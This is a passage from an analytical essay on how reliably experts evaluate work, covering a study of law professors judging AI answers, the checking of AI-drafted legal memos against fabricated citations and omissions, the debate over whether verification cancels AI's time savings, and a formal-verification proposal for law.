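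An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the scripts vary in quality. Suppose graders' errors have a variance of 4. If the quality of the scripts has a variance of 6, the reliability is 6/10, or .60. If the scripts are more alike, with a variance of 2, the same graders reach only 2/6, or .33. Memos from a few strong AI systems may well differ this little in quality, so evaluators comparing them could agree less often than examiners do without being less careful.

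Some disagreement between evaluators is due to chance, and some reflects different views about what matters. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined the grades that many judges gave to the same student papers. More than half of the variation came from random error or from individual readers' preferences. Rereading a paper may correct a slip, but it will not settle a disagreement about how much style matters.

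Two evaluators can agree about every aspect of a work and still give it different overall scores. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also give an overall score. They estimated how the reviewers as a group turn the three ratings into an overall score, then measured how far each review departed from this. Under a simplified model of the process, removing these departures would change nearly 16% of decisions on papers. The departures aren't necessarily mistakes, because the group's practice is only the prevailing way of weighing the three ratings.

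Examiners also disagree more where the grading rules don't give explicit guidance. In the Thai bar-exam study that Nagl describes, agreement among the three examiners was .36 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Where the grading rules were explicit, it was .75. The same people graded in both cases, so the low overall agreement probably reflects gaps in the rules more than the examiners' competence. We can't assume that any of these figures apply to designers or to people judging moral advice.

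### Why a panel is more reliable than its members

The figures of .58 and .96 describe the same professors and the same grades. Suppose that each grade is the sum of a script's quality and the grader's own error, and that the errors are independent and equally large on average. Choose units in which a single grade has a variance of 1. If one grader's reliability is *r*, quality contributes *r* of that variance and error contributes 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* grades leaves the quality part unchanged but divides the error variance by *k*, because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the mean is therefore

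*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For 17 professors with a reliability of .58 each, it gives (17 × .58) / (1 + 16 × .58), which is 9.86 / 10.28, or .96.

Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of evaluators needed for a target reliability *R*: *k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)), rounded up. The first row of this table is hypothetical, and the others use the American and German figures.

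| Reliability of one evaluator | Reliability of two | Evaluators needed for .80 | Evaluators needed for .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .57 | 6 | 14 |
| .58 | .73 | 3 | 7 |
| .63 | .77 | 3 | 6 |

A second opinion therefore helps quite a lot, and each one after that helps less. If one lawyer's reliability is .58, a client would need three lawyers to reach .80 and seven to reach .90. Few clients will pay for even three, so checks on most legal work are probably less reliable than a panel's figures suggest.

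The formula also assumes that evaluators judge independently. According to Nagl, graders who have already seen a grade tend to move towards it. If a partner reads an associate's favourable comments before approving the memo, the partner's approval is somewhat weaker evidence of the memo's quality than an independent judgment would be.

### Law professors compare AI answers with their colleagues'

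In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) treat agreement among evaluators as evidence of what the legal profession counts as a good answer, so that they can use it in place of an answer key.

Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all teach contract law from the same casebook, each submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten of each of four types. Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and discouraged research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words per answer, in line with the professors' sample answers.

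The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers. In each, a professor saw two unlabelled answers, at least one of them from an AI system, and had to choose the one she would rather give to a student. She could also flag either answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning.

On average, the AI systems won 75.33% of their contests with professors. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between about 3% and about 51% of their contests against AI.

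Judges also flagged AI answers as harmful less often than professors' answers. On average, 3.53% of the judges who saw an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. But individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, and the lowest was below the rate for either AI system.

The advantage was similar for all four types of question. The paper's list of questions also records whether the professor who submitted each one thought it had a clear answer.

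| Type of question | Example | Labelled as having a clear answer | AI win rate (Gemini / NotebookLM) | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and codes | What happened in a named case? | 9 of 10 | 77.2% / 76.8% | about .68 |
| Doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 6 of 10 | between the rows above and below | about .65 |
| Hypotheticals | Can someone revoke a $10,000 prize when the swimmers are halfway through the race? | 8 of 10 | 74.2% / 72.7% | about .65 |
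| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? | 1 of 10 | between the highest and lowest rates | about .77 |

Salinas and colleagues infer that the professors who judged the answers share a professional standard and that the AI answers meet it. They argue that the professors would have agreed less often about which answer was better if they had only been following personal taste.

Salinas and colleagues' main test compares the judges' observed agreement with a minimum. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who made the same choice between a given AI answer and professor's answer. If *p* is the share of judges who chose the AI answer, the researchers set the minimum at |1 − 2*p*|. Observed agreement tended to be well above this, which they take as a sign that the judges shared a standard.

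This test is much weaker than it looks, because under these formulas observed agreement can never fall below the minimum. If four judges split two against two, the most divided they can be, *p* is .5 and the minimum is 0. But two of the six pairs of judges still agree, so observed agreement is .33. By this test, even that panel would seem to agree more than private taste requires.

A fairer baseline assumes that each judge independently chooses the AI answer 76% of the time. Two judges would then agree about 63.5% of the time (.76² + .24²). Actual agreement was only a few percentage points higher on three of the four types of question, but about 13 points higher on policy questions. The comparison is rough because win rates vary a little between types.

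The high agreement on policy could reflect a shared sense of what makes a good argument. It could also mean that most professors could not say enough about policy in three minutes, and that every judge noticed. Another of the paper's analyses provides better evidence for a shared standard. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over an AI answer when that professor did well with the other judges. The professors therefore probably share some standard, but this does not show that the standard favors legally sound answers.

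### What the professors' preference can support

The title of Stanford Law School's announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, is broader than the data support. The AI systems beat answers that professors wrote quickly and without research. This is a fair imitation of office hours, as the researchers intended, but it sets a low bar for other legal work. A client who needs a memo would expect a lawyer to spend more than three minutes on it. When Salinas and colleagues left out answers from professors who didn't teach the topic or had to look something up, the results barely changed. But this removed only 14 of 153 answers, and it can't show how the professors would have done with an afternoon for research.

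The judges also didn't verify the answers. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds, which is long enough to read two short answers and notice a familiar mistake, but not to look up a case. When both answers are wrong, one still wins the comparison. A judge can flag both, but only if she recognises the errors.

The study could have checked whether the preferred answers were correct on 24 of the 40 questions, including eight of the ten hypotheticals, because professors had labelled those as having a clear answer. The paper reports that AI won on these questions too, but not how often the winning answer was correct.

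Preference can still be informative. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of tutoring for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, measured what experts preferred and what students learned. Students tended to dispute fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems experts liked best, with a rank correlation of .71 on quantitative problems. Because a disputed answer may be correct, this only hints that the experts' preferences tracked accuracy. The study also found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, but it based this finding on students' learning, which Salinas and colleagues did not measure.

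Nagl describes a closer parallel in law. Practising attorneys compared pairs of answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality, and their choices matched the intended order almost perfectly. However, the better answers were better in every respect, so the attorneys could have got the order right from surface cues alone, such as fluency and length.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether such cues explain the professors' choices. They measured seven features of each answer's wording, including its length, readability and how confident it sounded, and used these to predict which answer a judge would choose. Length was the strongest predictor. A difference of one standard deviation in log length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 65%. Answers that were easier to read or asked the student more questions were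 more likely to lose.

The AI answers won more often than the seven features predicted, so a preference for longer answers probably doesn't fully explain their success. The rest of their advantage may still come from style rather than legal substance, because two answers can match on all seven features while one reads like a textbook and the other like a hurried email. Length can also reflect substance, since the extra words may state an exception that the shorter answer leaves out. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the AI systems' success came from getting the law right.

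Style may also have revealed whether a person or an AI wrote an answer. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of AI answers to Indian legal exams, reports that graders of unlabelled scripts often commented that one looked AI-written. Salinas and colleagues standardised the formatting and warned their judges that human authors also used phrases like "great question". The judges may still have guessed, and suspecting AI could have biased them for or against an answer.

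The panel was also narrow. Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook, and 16 took part. Of those 16, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of those invited, and 94% had tenure, compared with 83%. They acknowledge that the standard they estimate is this group's. Professors who teach from the same book may also agree partly because they have the same examples and explanations in mind.

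*The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on the study, accepts that some ways of applying doctrine are better than others, but points out that law also depends on disagreement and that some of the best teaching rejects the consensus. Agreement among evaluators may therefore reward an AI for reliably giving the profession's middle view. Such an AI could explain the law well while making legal thought more uniform.

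If a few judges find an argument excellent and most find it odd, it will lose to a competent summary of the existing law. Its win rate will not show whether it lost because it was wrong or because it was unfamiliar. This matters less for the study's own purpose than for other uses. A first-year student who asks whether a counteroffer ends an offer needs the conventional answer, but some clients can win only by challenging the conventional view.

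### Why agreement does not prove validity

A score is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. It has to be somewhat reliable to do that, since grades that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely. But evaluators can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. For example, any two people who count the citations in a memo should get the same number, but the count is weak evidence of whether the advice is good.

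A law professor makes a similar complaint about grading by checklist in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judgment Calls in Grading Law School Exams*. The professor argues that a checklist makes grading look objective but measures little that a future employer would want to know. The professor instead asks how far to trust a lawyer who wrote this answer. That question seems closer to what matters, but the professor's grades can't show whether the resulting impression is accurate, and a colleague might form a different one.

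Shared errors are especially hard to detect because they raise an intraclass correlation in the same way as differences in quality. Suppose all graders overvalue long answers, and length is unrelated to quality. Suppose also that quality accounts for .40 of the variance in a single grade, the shared preference for length for .18, and each grader's own error for .42. The graders agree about both quality and length, so the reliability of one grader is .40 + .18, or .58, the same as in Klein and Hart's study. The average of seventeen graders' grades has a reliability of .96.

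But quality accounts for only .40 / (.40 + .18 + .42/17), or 66%, of the variation in the panel's mean grades. Adding more graders could raise that share to at most .40/.58, or 69%, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of their shared preference for length.

These proportions are invented, and finding the real ones would take evidence beyond the grades. The .58 and .96 would be the same if the liking for length contributed nothing, or if it contributed everything and quality nothing.

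Law examiners may make the same errors as one another. According to Nagl, grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Length may partly reflect how much a candidate had to say, but neat handwriting is no sign of legal skill. But Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that professors also gave higher grades to essays that concentrated on major issues and argued both sides. Examiners thus seem to share a standard that rewards both legal skill and some things that merely accompany it.

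AI could make agreement among evaluators a less reliable sign that they are right. Examiners who reward fluency may usually be right to, because a student who writes at length and fluently about a doctrine has often understood it. But a language model can write fluently about almost any doctrine, including one it has got wrong. If evaluators also reward fluency in AI-written memos, they could agree with one another as much as before but be right less often.

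Attempts to identify the best graders can run into the same problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Noise in Law School Grading* describes a paper by Chilton, Joy, Rozema and Thomas that defines better graders as those whose grades correlate more closely with students' final averages. This is a sensible way to find professors who grade erratically, but the averages consist largely of other professors' grades. If only one professor noticed that the most polished essays had misread a statute, she would count as a worse grader by this measure.

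Researchers can test for errors that evaluators share by changing the work being evaluated. They can pad an answer without adding substance and see whether its score rises, or plant an error and count how many evaluators catch it. These tests can work even for settlement advice, where nobody has an answer key, because a researcher doesn't need to know whether the client should settle to know that padding shouldn't improve the score.

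### When a minority view should count

When a single evaluator's reliability is only about .6, someone on a panel will often give an unusual score by chance. Dissent alone is therefore not a reason to distrust the majority, and the dissenter's reasons matter more than the fact that they disagreed.

Suppose 16 lawyers score a memo out of 18. Fifteen give it 14, and one gives it 3 because a higher court has overturned the main case it relies on. The mean is 13.3, which still looks very good. But if the dissenter is right, the memo may be worthless, and the other 15 would probably agree once they read the ruling. The panel should check the ruling before averaging the scores, because averaging treats what she knows as random error.

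A disagreement about how to weigh considerations needs different treatment, because there may be no fact the evaluators can look up to settle it. Suppose two lawyers would go to trial and a third would settle because she gives more weight to the client's dread of testifying. Being outnumbered doesn't make the third lawyer wrong. The lawyers should give the client both recommendations and explain why they disagree, because the client knows better than they do how much she dreads testifying.

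A minority also deserves more weight when it has relevant knowledge that the majority lacks, such as the only housing lawyer on a panel judging a memo about a lease. The size of the majority matters less when its members all trained the same way or read the first reviewer's comments before forming a view. One precaution is to have each evaluator record a score and reasons before seeing anyone else's, so that a reviewer who might have gone along with her colleagues leaves an objection they can check.

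Sometimes a dissenter feels that something is wrong with a memo but can't say what. If feedback on her past assessments has been sparse or unreliable, her experience gives her colleagues little reason to trust that feeling over their own judgement. It may still be worth spending an hour rereading the memo, particularly if the client could lose their home.

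## How is AI-drafted legal work checked?

A second lawyer's approval of an AI-written memo is weak evidence unless she has actually checked it. An invented example shows what that involves.

Tom sells dental software and wants to work for a rival firm. His contract has a non-compete clause that bars him from joining any competitor within 50 miles for two years after he leaves. Courts in his imaginary state enforce such a clause only if it is reasonable, meaning that it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as its trade secrets, and restricts the employee no more than that interest requires. Tom's lawyer asks an AI system for a memo, which concludes that the clause is unenforceable because it is unreasonable, so Tom can start his new job on Monday.

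### Five flaws in one memo

The memo cites twelve cases and reads well, but it has five flaws. The times below are rough guesses at how long each check would take for the whole memo.

| Flaw | Check that finds it | Time | What the lawyer must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harlow v. Pell*, the authority for saying that two years is too long, does not exist. | Look up every citation in a database of cases. | 15 minutes | How to read a citation |
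| A quotation reads "Two years is unreasonable." The judge wrote "Two years is unreasonable where the employee held no confidential information." | Compare every quotation with the original. | 45 minutes | That the missing condition matters for Tom |
| A real case, cited to show that 50 miles is too far, turned on an unsigned contract. | Read all twelve cases. | 2 hours | How to tell what a court decided from an argument it only reported |
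| The memo leaves out a recent appeal ruling that lets judges shorten an excessive restriction and enforce the rest. | Search the law afresh, without starting from the memo. | 2 hours | That a court may repair an unreasonable clause |
| The memo argues that Tom's confidentiality agreement already protects his employer, so the non-compete is unnecessary. Tom emailed himself the customer list before he resigned. | Interview Tom and read his file. | 1 hour | What the employer could do with this argument |

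Almost anyone can spot a case that AI has invented. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a free lookup tool from Free Law Project, the non-profit that published her article. The tool's version for software developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known citations and flags any it can't find.

The lawyer has to check the memo against a source other than the AI system that wrote it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations notorious, the lawyers submitted copies of the missing opinions after the court expressed doubts. ChatGPT had made those up too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

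Other lawyers' briefs are also an unreliable place to check citations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, listed the fake citations that one immigration firm had filed. The same non-existent case, "Eduardo v. Garland", appeared in briefs for two different clients. Haber warns in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that fabricated citations can spread through brief banks, the collections of old briefs that lawyers copy from.

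The altered quotation is harder to find. A simple search can expose some false quotations. In an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces, a judge searched Google for a quotation that a lawyer had attributed to *Mata* and found that it came from an article about the case. But a search for "Two years is unreasonable" would find those words in the case that Tom's memo cites, because the AI only cut the sentence short. His lawyer has to read the full sentence to find the missing condition. She also has to know that Tom handled the customer list, or the omission might seem harmless.

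A search can also find a quotation in a different case from the one cited. One quotation in the *LNU* briefs does not appear in the decision the lawyers cited for it but does appear in another decision by the same court.

Tom's lawyer can find the misused case only by reading it closely. The Ninth Circuit separates fabrications (cases or quotations that do not exist) from inaccuracies, where a real authority does not support what the writer claims. The court suggests that inaccuracies may be more dangerous in the long run because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. One common inaccuracy is presenting an argument as the court's own view when the court rejected it.

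Some inaccuracies are still easy to spot. The *LNU* lawyers cited a decision about a late request to reopen a case as if it concerned translation errors, and a reader would notice the mismatch within minutes. The problem with the case in Tom's memo is harder to spot. The case does concern a 50-mile non-compete, and the opinion first describes the employee's complaint about the distance at length, but the court released him because his employer never signed the contract.

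A citator is a service that lists later decisions citing a case and warns if a court has overturned it. It will show Tom's lawyer the missing ruling only if that ruling cites one of the memo's twelve cases. Otherwise, the lawyer has to think to ask what a court does with a clause it finds unreasonable. The answer could reverse the advice. If a judge can cut the restriction to one year and 20 miles and enforce the narrower version, Tom may be in breach on Monday even though the memo is right that the original clause went too far.

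The argument about the confidentiality agreement is defensible. A court might well accept that a narrower agreement gives the employer all the protection it needs, and a law professor grading the memo might give the argument credit. There is no single correct way to write a legal filing, as *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out, and reasonable people disagree about strategy. But making this argument could lead the employer to look closely at an agreement that Tom has probably broken, and a lawsuit over the customer list could cost him more than spending a year out of the industry would.

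Hicks reports that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, recently tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. According to Hicks, catching weak arguments of this kind requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Tom's lawyer should probably interview him before she does the other checks, although the interview seems the least connected with the text. Once she knows about the customer list, she has a reason to check both the shortened quotation and the argument about confidentiality more closely.

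### What courts have found

Courts mostly encounter the flaws at the top of that table. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By November 2026 it held more than 2,000, according to Hicks. Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

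These figures show that many people skip even a 15-minute check. They can't be used to work out how often AI-drafted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

*LNU v. Blanche* shows how this can happen in a firm that appears to have safeguards. The lawyers told the court that their firm banned generative AI and required its brief writers, who were unlicensed law graduates, to check their own citations. The supervising lawyers reviewed the drafts but admitted that they "do not normally vet citations used by the Brief writer". No licensed lawyer at the firm read the cases the writer had cited, and the government's lawyers did not flag the invented ones in their reply.

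One of the supervising lawyers noticed the two fake cases while preparing for oral argument. The firm then asked to replace them with real cases that had similar names, and called the fake citations typographical errors. A lookup would have found the new cases, but neither supported the point for which the firm cited it. The judges suspended both lawyers from practising before the court for six months, mainly because they had repeatedly misled it about where the errors came from. Each lawyer also had to pay $2,500, according to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026).

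The firm's clients nevertheless won their petition. A lawyer who judged the brief by that result would have concluded that it was good work. Hogarth and colleagues describe this kind of misleading feedback, and it is a reason not to let a good outcome replace checking.

According to the Ninth Circuit, a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing false material, whoever or whatever produced it. The court did not object to the use of AI. By signing, the lawyer attests that she has reviewed the filing, so she has to read every authority in it and make sure that it is real and accurately described, not just confirm that each case exists and is roughly on topic.

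Senior lawyers can't leave the checking to their juniors either. *Hill v. Workday* (2026), an order from a federal court in California, requires a supervising lawyer at minimum to read and understand every pleading and check its citations. The judge fined a lawyer primarily for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such a fine as rare.

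Opposing counsel sometimes catch errors that the drafting lawyer missed. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. But in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), nobody noticed the fake citations until the court did its own research. The lawyer said he had given the AI program real cases from his own research, but the brief still contained invented ones. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute that Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* recounts, both sides filed citations that AI had invented.

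Tom's memo may never have an opponent. The same is true of much of the legal advice people get from chatbots without a lawyer. Most of the Reddit accounts in *Credible, Not Always Correct* mention no verification.

Lawyers may fix only the errors that someone points out. Ehrlich (2025) describes a case in which a special master, a court-appointed official who handles part of a dispute, asked a law firm about two citations he could not locate. The firm sent back a brief without those two but left the other false citations in place. When one citation turns out to be fake, it makes sense to check all the others, since they probably came from the same source.

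Hopkins describes the case of *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes* in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A Florida lawyer said he had removed the invented authorities from an AI draft, but the appeal court still received the uncorrected version. Hopkins concludes that reviewers should tie their approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. Tom's lawyer could do this by comparing the file she approved with the file she is about to send, which takes about a minute.

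Courts do not always believe such explanations. Lawyers for MyPillow's founder also said they had filed the wrong draft, but Judge Nina Wang was not persuaded and fined two of them $3,000 each, according to Michigan Public (2025). The recommendation to track versions is still sound, because a lawyer with a record of the approved version could prove what happened.

Reported cases overrepresent flaws that are easy to prove. A judge who searches for *Harlow v. Pell* and finds nothing needs no further argument. If Tom's lawyer filed a brief that omitted the ruling on shortened restrictions, the judge might suspect carelessness, but the lawyer could answer that she thought the ruling did not apply. The Ninth Circuit concedes that some inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. No judge is likely to write an opinion blaming AI for the argument that exposes Tom to a second lawsuit.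 The database therefore contains few hard-to-prove flaws, but this is very weak evidence that they are rare.

New rules may reinforce this bias. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could truthfully certify this for a brief that omits the most important ruling against her client.

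### Does checking use up the time saved?

Thorough checking takes time, and some people doubt that AI saves lawyers any once they have done it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that every gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so that the net value to lawyers is often negligible. As a simple sum:

net value = time saved in drafting − time spent checking

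Yuvaraj expects the second term to be large for two reasons. AI systems cannot determine whether their output is true, and they often don't show how they reached it. Lawyers, meanwhile, must stand behind the accuracy of everything they submit. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) describes the cost of verification as one of time, skill and ethical attention.

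Suppose Tom's lawyer would need nine hours to produce his memo by hand: one to interview him, four to find and read cases, and four to write. The AI produces a draft in half an hour, which seems to save eight and a half hours. But the five checks in the table take six hours, so she actually saves two and a half. If she only looks up the citations, which takes 15 minutes, she saves eight and a quarter hours but misses four of the five flaws.

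Five of those six hours of checking go on interviewing Tom, searching the law and reading cases. She would have needed those five hours without AI too, because, as the Ninth Circuit stresses, the duty to read every authority is the same however a lawyer prepares a brief. Using AI adds the other hour, which she spends looking up citations and comparing quotations. She would hardly need to do this for cases she had found and copied from herself. AI also saves her three and a half hours of writing.

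This makes the paradox look less general than Yuvaraj suggests. If next year's system drafts the memo in one minute instead of 30, checking it will take no longer. Checking would take longer if faster drafting led the lawyer to send Tom a memo with 30 cases instead of 12, or to produce memos that nobody would have paid for before. The paradox is more plausible as a prediction about how firms will use AI than as a law about any single document.

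The net value can still be negative. Hopkins imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced member of staff. The net value also depends on the task. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that the paradox rests on no new empirical evidence. It adds that firms adopt AI for parts of their files, so failing at legal research would not make AI useless.

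In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the results blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a similar trial with two newer kinds of tool. Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, looked up legal sources and based its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, worked through problems in steps before answering. Both date from 2024. The researchers gave 127 upper-level law students six tasks and randomly assigned them one of the tools or no AI. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the tasks as typical of a junior associate's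 work.

The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. An earlier version reported gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Both tools also improved work quality on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Two law firms and two law schools funded the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access but no money.

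These results are evidence against the claim that AI's net value is usually negligible, because the students' time included whatever checking they chose to do. If quality stayed the same, a 50% gain in productivity would mean finishing the work in two-thirds of the time.

But the trial can't show what happens when lawyers check everything they should, because the students did not have to sign a court filing or face a client who had acted on their advice. With a gain of 130%, the top of the published range, a nine-hour memo would take just under four hours. That is less than Tom's lawyer needs to interview him, search the law and read the cases. Gains that large probably come from assignments that require less research, or from students who checked less than a court would expect. According to the article, the tools did exceptionally well at drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints,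 which fits the first explanation.

The graders could also have missed important things. When an assignment's facts are fixed, a student can't discover, for example, that the client emailed himself a customer list, and a grader is unlikely to deduct points for an argument that such a fact would make harmful.

The most relevant evidence on errors is getting old. Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries in 2024, counting inaccuracies as hallucinations. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit still cited these as the latest independent figures it knew of, but acknowledged that the rates may have fallen. Harvey's test of AI-written briefs is more recent and covers omissions and bad concessions, but Harvey sells such tools. Its results suggest that as models improve, a larger share of the remaining flaws can be found only by expensive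 checks. If so, a fall in fake citations would cut the cost of checking by much less than one might hope.

This evidence does not settle the dispute. Yuvaraj explains convincingly why lawyers must check, and the court cases show that many do not. Schwarcz and colleagues have the better evidence on time, but it comes from students using tools that are now two years old. A decisive trial would give practising lawyers current tools, require them to check their work to the standard for a court filing, and plant errors of all five kinds to see how many they catch. Checking also depends on experience that AI may make harder to acquire, as a federal judge warned in *Hill v. Foundation Media* in September 2026. A trial lasting a few weeks could not measure that effect.

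### Formally verified law

Checking would cost less if software could take over some of the expensive checks. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose adapting a method from mathematics, in which language models suggest proof steps and a separate program accepts or rejects each one.

In their design, a language model first translates the relevant law into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legislation. Catala represents a rule as a general statement with exceptions. For example, former employees may work wherever they like, except where a valid non-compete applies. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns the general rule's result when that rule's condition is met, and reports a gap when it is not.

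A small program called a kernel, which contains no language model, then checks the translation. It looks for category mistakes and missing outcomes, and it tests whether the rules can break a stated constraint. To check that a tax is never negative, for example, it searches for inputs that would make it negative, and either produces a counterexample or proves that none exists. Finally, a language model turns the verified steps into a readable explanation.

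This works best for questions that come down to calculation. Translating the rules for French family benefits into Catala helped reveal a bug in the official software. Heydari and Leowald show how to formalise German rules for calculating deadlines, and cite an Oregon insurer that attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines. In Tom's case, the kernel could calculate the day his two years end.

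For questions that require judgement, such as whether a restriction is reasonable, the kernel can check only the structure of the argument. Heydari and Leowald's example is the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, under which Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect trade between states. Courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel makes sure that an analysis addresses all five in the right order and that its conclusions are consistent. It cannot check whether the activity is economic, and Heydari and Leowald say no formal system can.

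A similar check might have helped with Tom's memo. If the formal version of the law included a step for deciding whether a court can shorten an excessive restriction, the kernel would reject a memo that skipped it, and his lawyer would know to look for the missing ruling. This works only if the people or systems that formalised the law accounted for the ruling. Heydari and Leowald call the distance between the law and its formal version the specification gap, and they acknowledge that the kernel cannot guarantee that the formal version is correct.

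Their own example shows how easily this gap can arise. They encode the rule that if an activity is not economic, the other four factors cannot justify the regulation. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), however, the Supreme Court said it need not adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the encoded rule is too strict, but the kernel would enforce it every time.

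Heydari and Leowald respond to the worry about open texture by arguing that precedent keeps reducing it. Each time a court decides a doubtful case, similar cases become settled, and software can check more of them. This is true of many routine questions, but a settled question can reopen. One of their footnotes describes an appeal court that relied on an earlier ruling about a construction platform to decide that a dredge was not a vessel. The Supreme Court then held that the dredge was a vessel. Someone also has to judge whether a new case resembles an old one in the ways that matter. Whether a non-compete is reasonable depends so heavily on the facts that two are seldom alike.

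Heydari and Leowald have also not tested their proposed design or compared it with ordinary legal AI. They cite a study in which a language model translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but syntactically valid code can still misstate the law.

Even a perfect formal version of the law would not have protected Tom from the argument about his confidentiality agreement. The argument is valid and addresses a factor the court has to consider, so it could pass every structural check, and his lawyer would still have to ask him what he took with him when he left.

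## How can an AI's ethical judgement be checked?

A doctor who asks an AI system whether she may break a patient's confidence has to examine the reasoning behind each answer. She can look up statistics and professional rules, but she can't look up the morally right answer the way Tom's lawyer can look up the ruling that his memo left out. She also can't assume that an answer is wrong because a good colleague would give the opposite one, since both may be defensible.

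### One test result, two answers

Suppose Anna, who is recovering from breast cancer, learns that she carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene. Her younger sister Ruth may have inherited it too. The sisters have fallen out, and Anna forbids her doctor to tell Ruth. In this invented case, the doctor asks two AI systems whether she may tell Ruth anyway. One makes a case for telling:

> Yes. Ruth has a 50% chance of carrying the same variant, and about 70% of women who carry it develop breast cancer by age 80. Regular scans or preventive surgery could save her life. Anna's privacy matters, but it cannot outweigh a life, and genetic information belongs to the whole family.

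The other makes a case for silence:

> No. Anna took the test in confidence, and if doctors reveal such results, other people will avoid testing. Most carriers never develop cancer, so the danger to Ruth is remote. If she is worried about her health, she can ask for a test herself.

The case for silence is wrong to treat the danger to Ruth as remote, because most women with a harmful BRCA1 variant develop breast cancer. The figures in the case for telling are about right, but the doctor needs to combine them. If Ruth's risk is 70% with the variant and about 13% without it, like the average woman's, her overall risk is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 13%, or roughly 42%. Whether other people would avoid testing is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer, because people may not do what they tell a survey they would do.

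Each answer leaves out someone's interests. The case for silence doesn't account for the fact that Ruth can't ask for a test for a risk she has never heard of. The case for telling her leaves out that she might prefer not to know, and that Anna may have a good reason for refusing. Both answers also leave out the options in between. The doctor could ask Anna why she objects, give her time, or offer to write to Ruth without naming Anna, though Ruth has only one sister and will probably guess.

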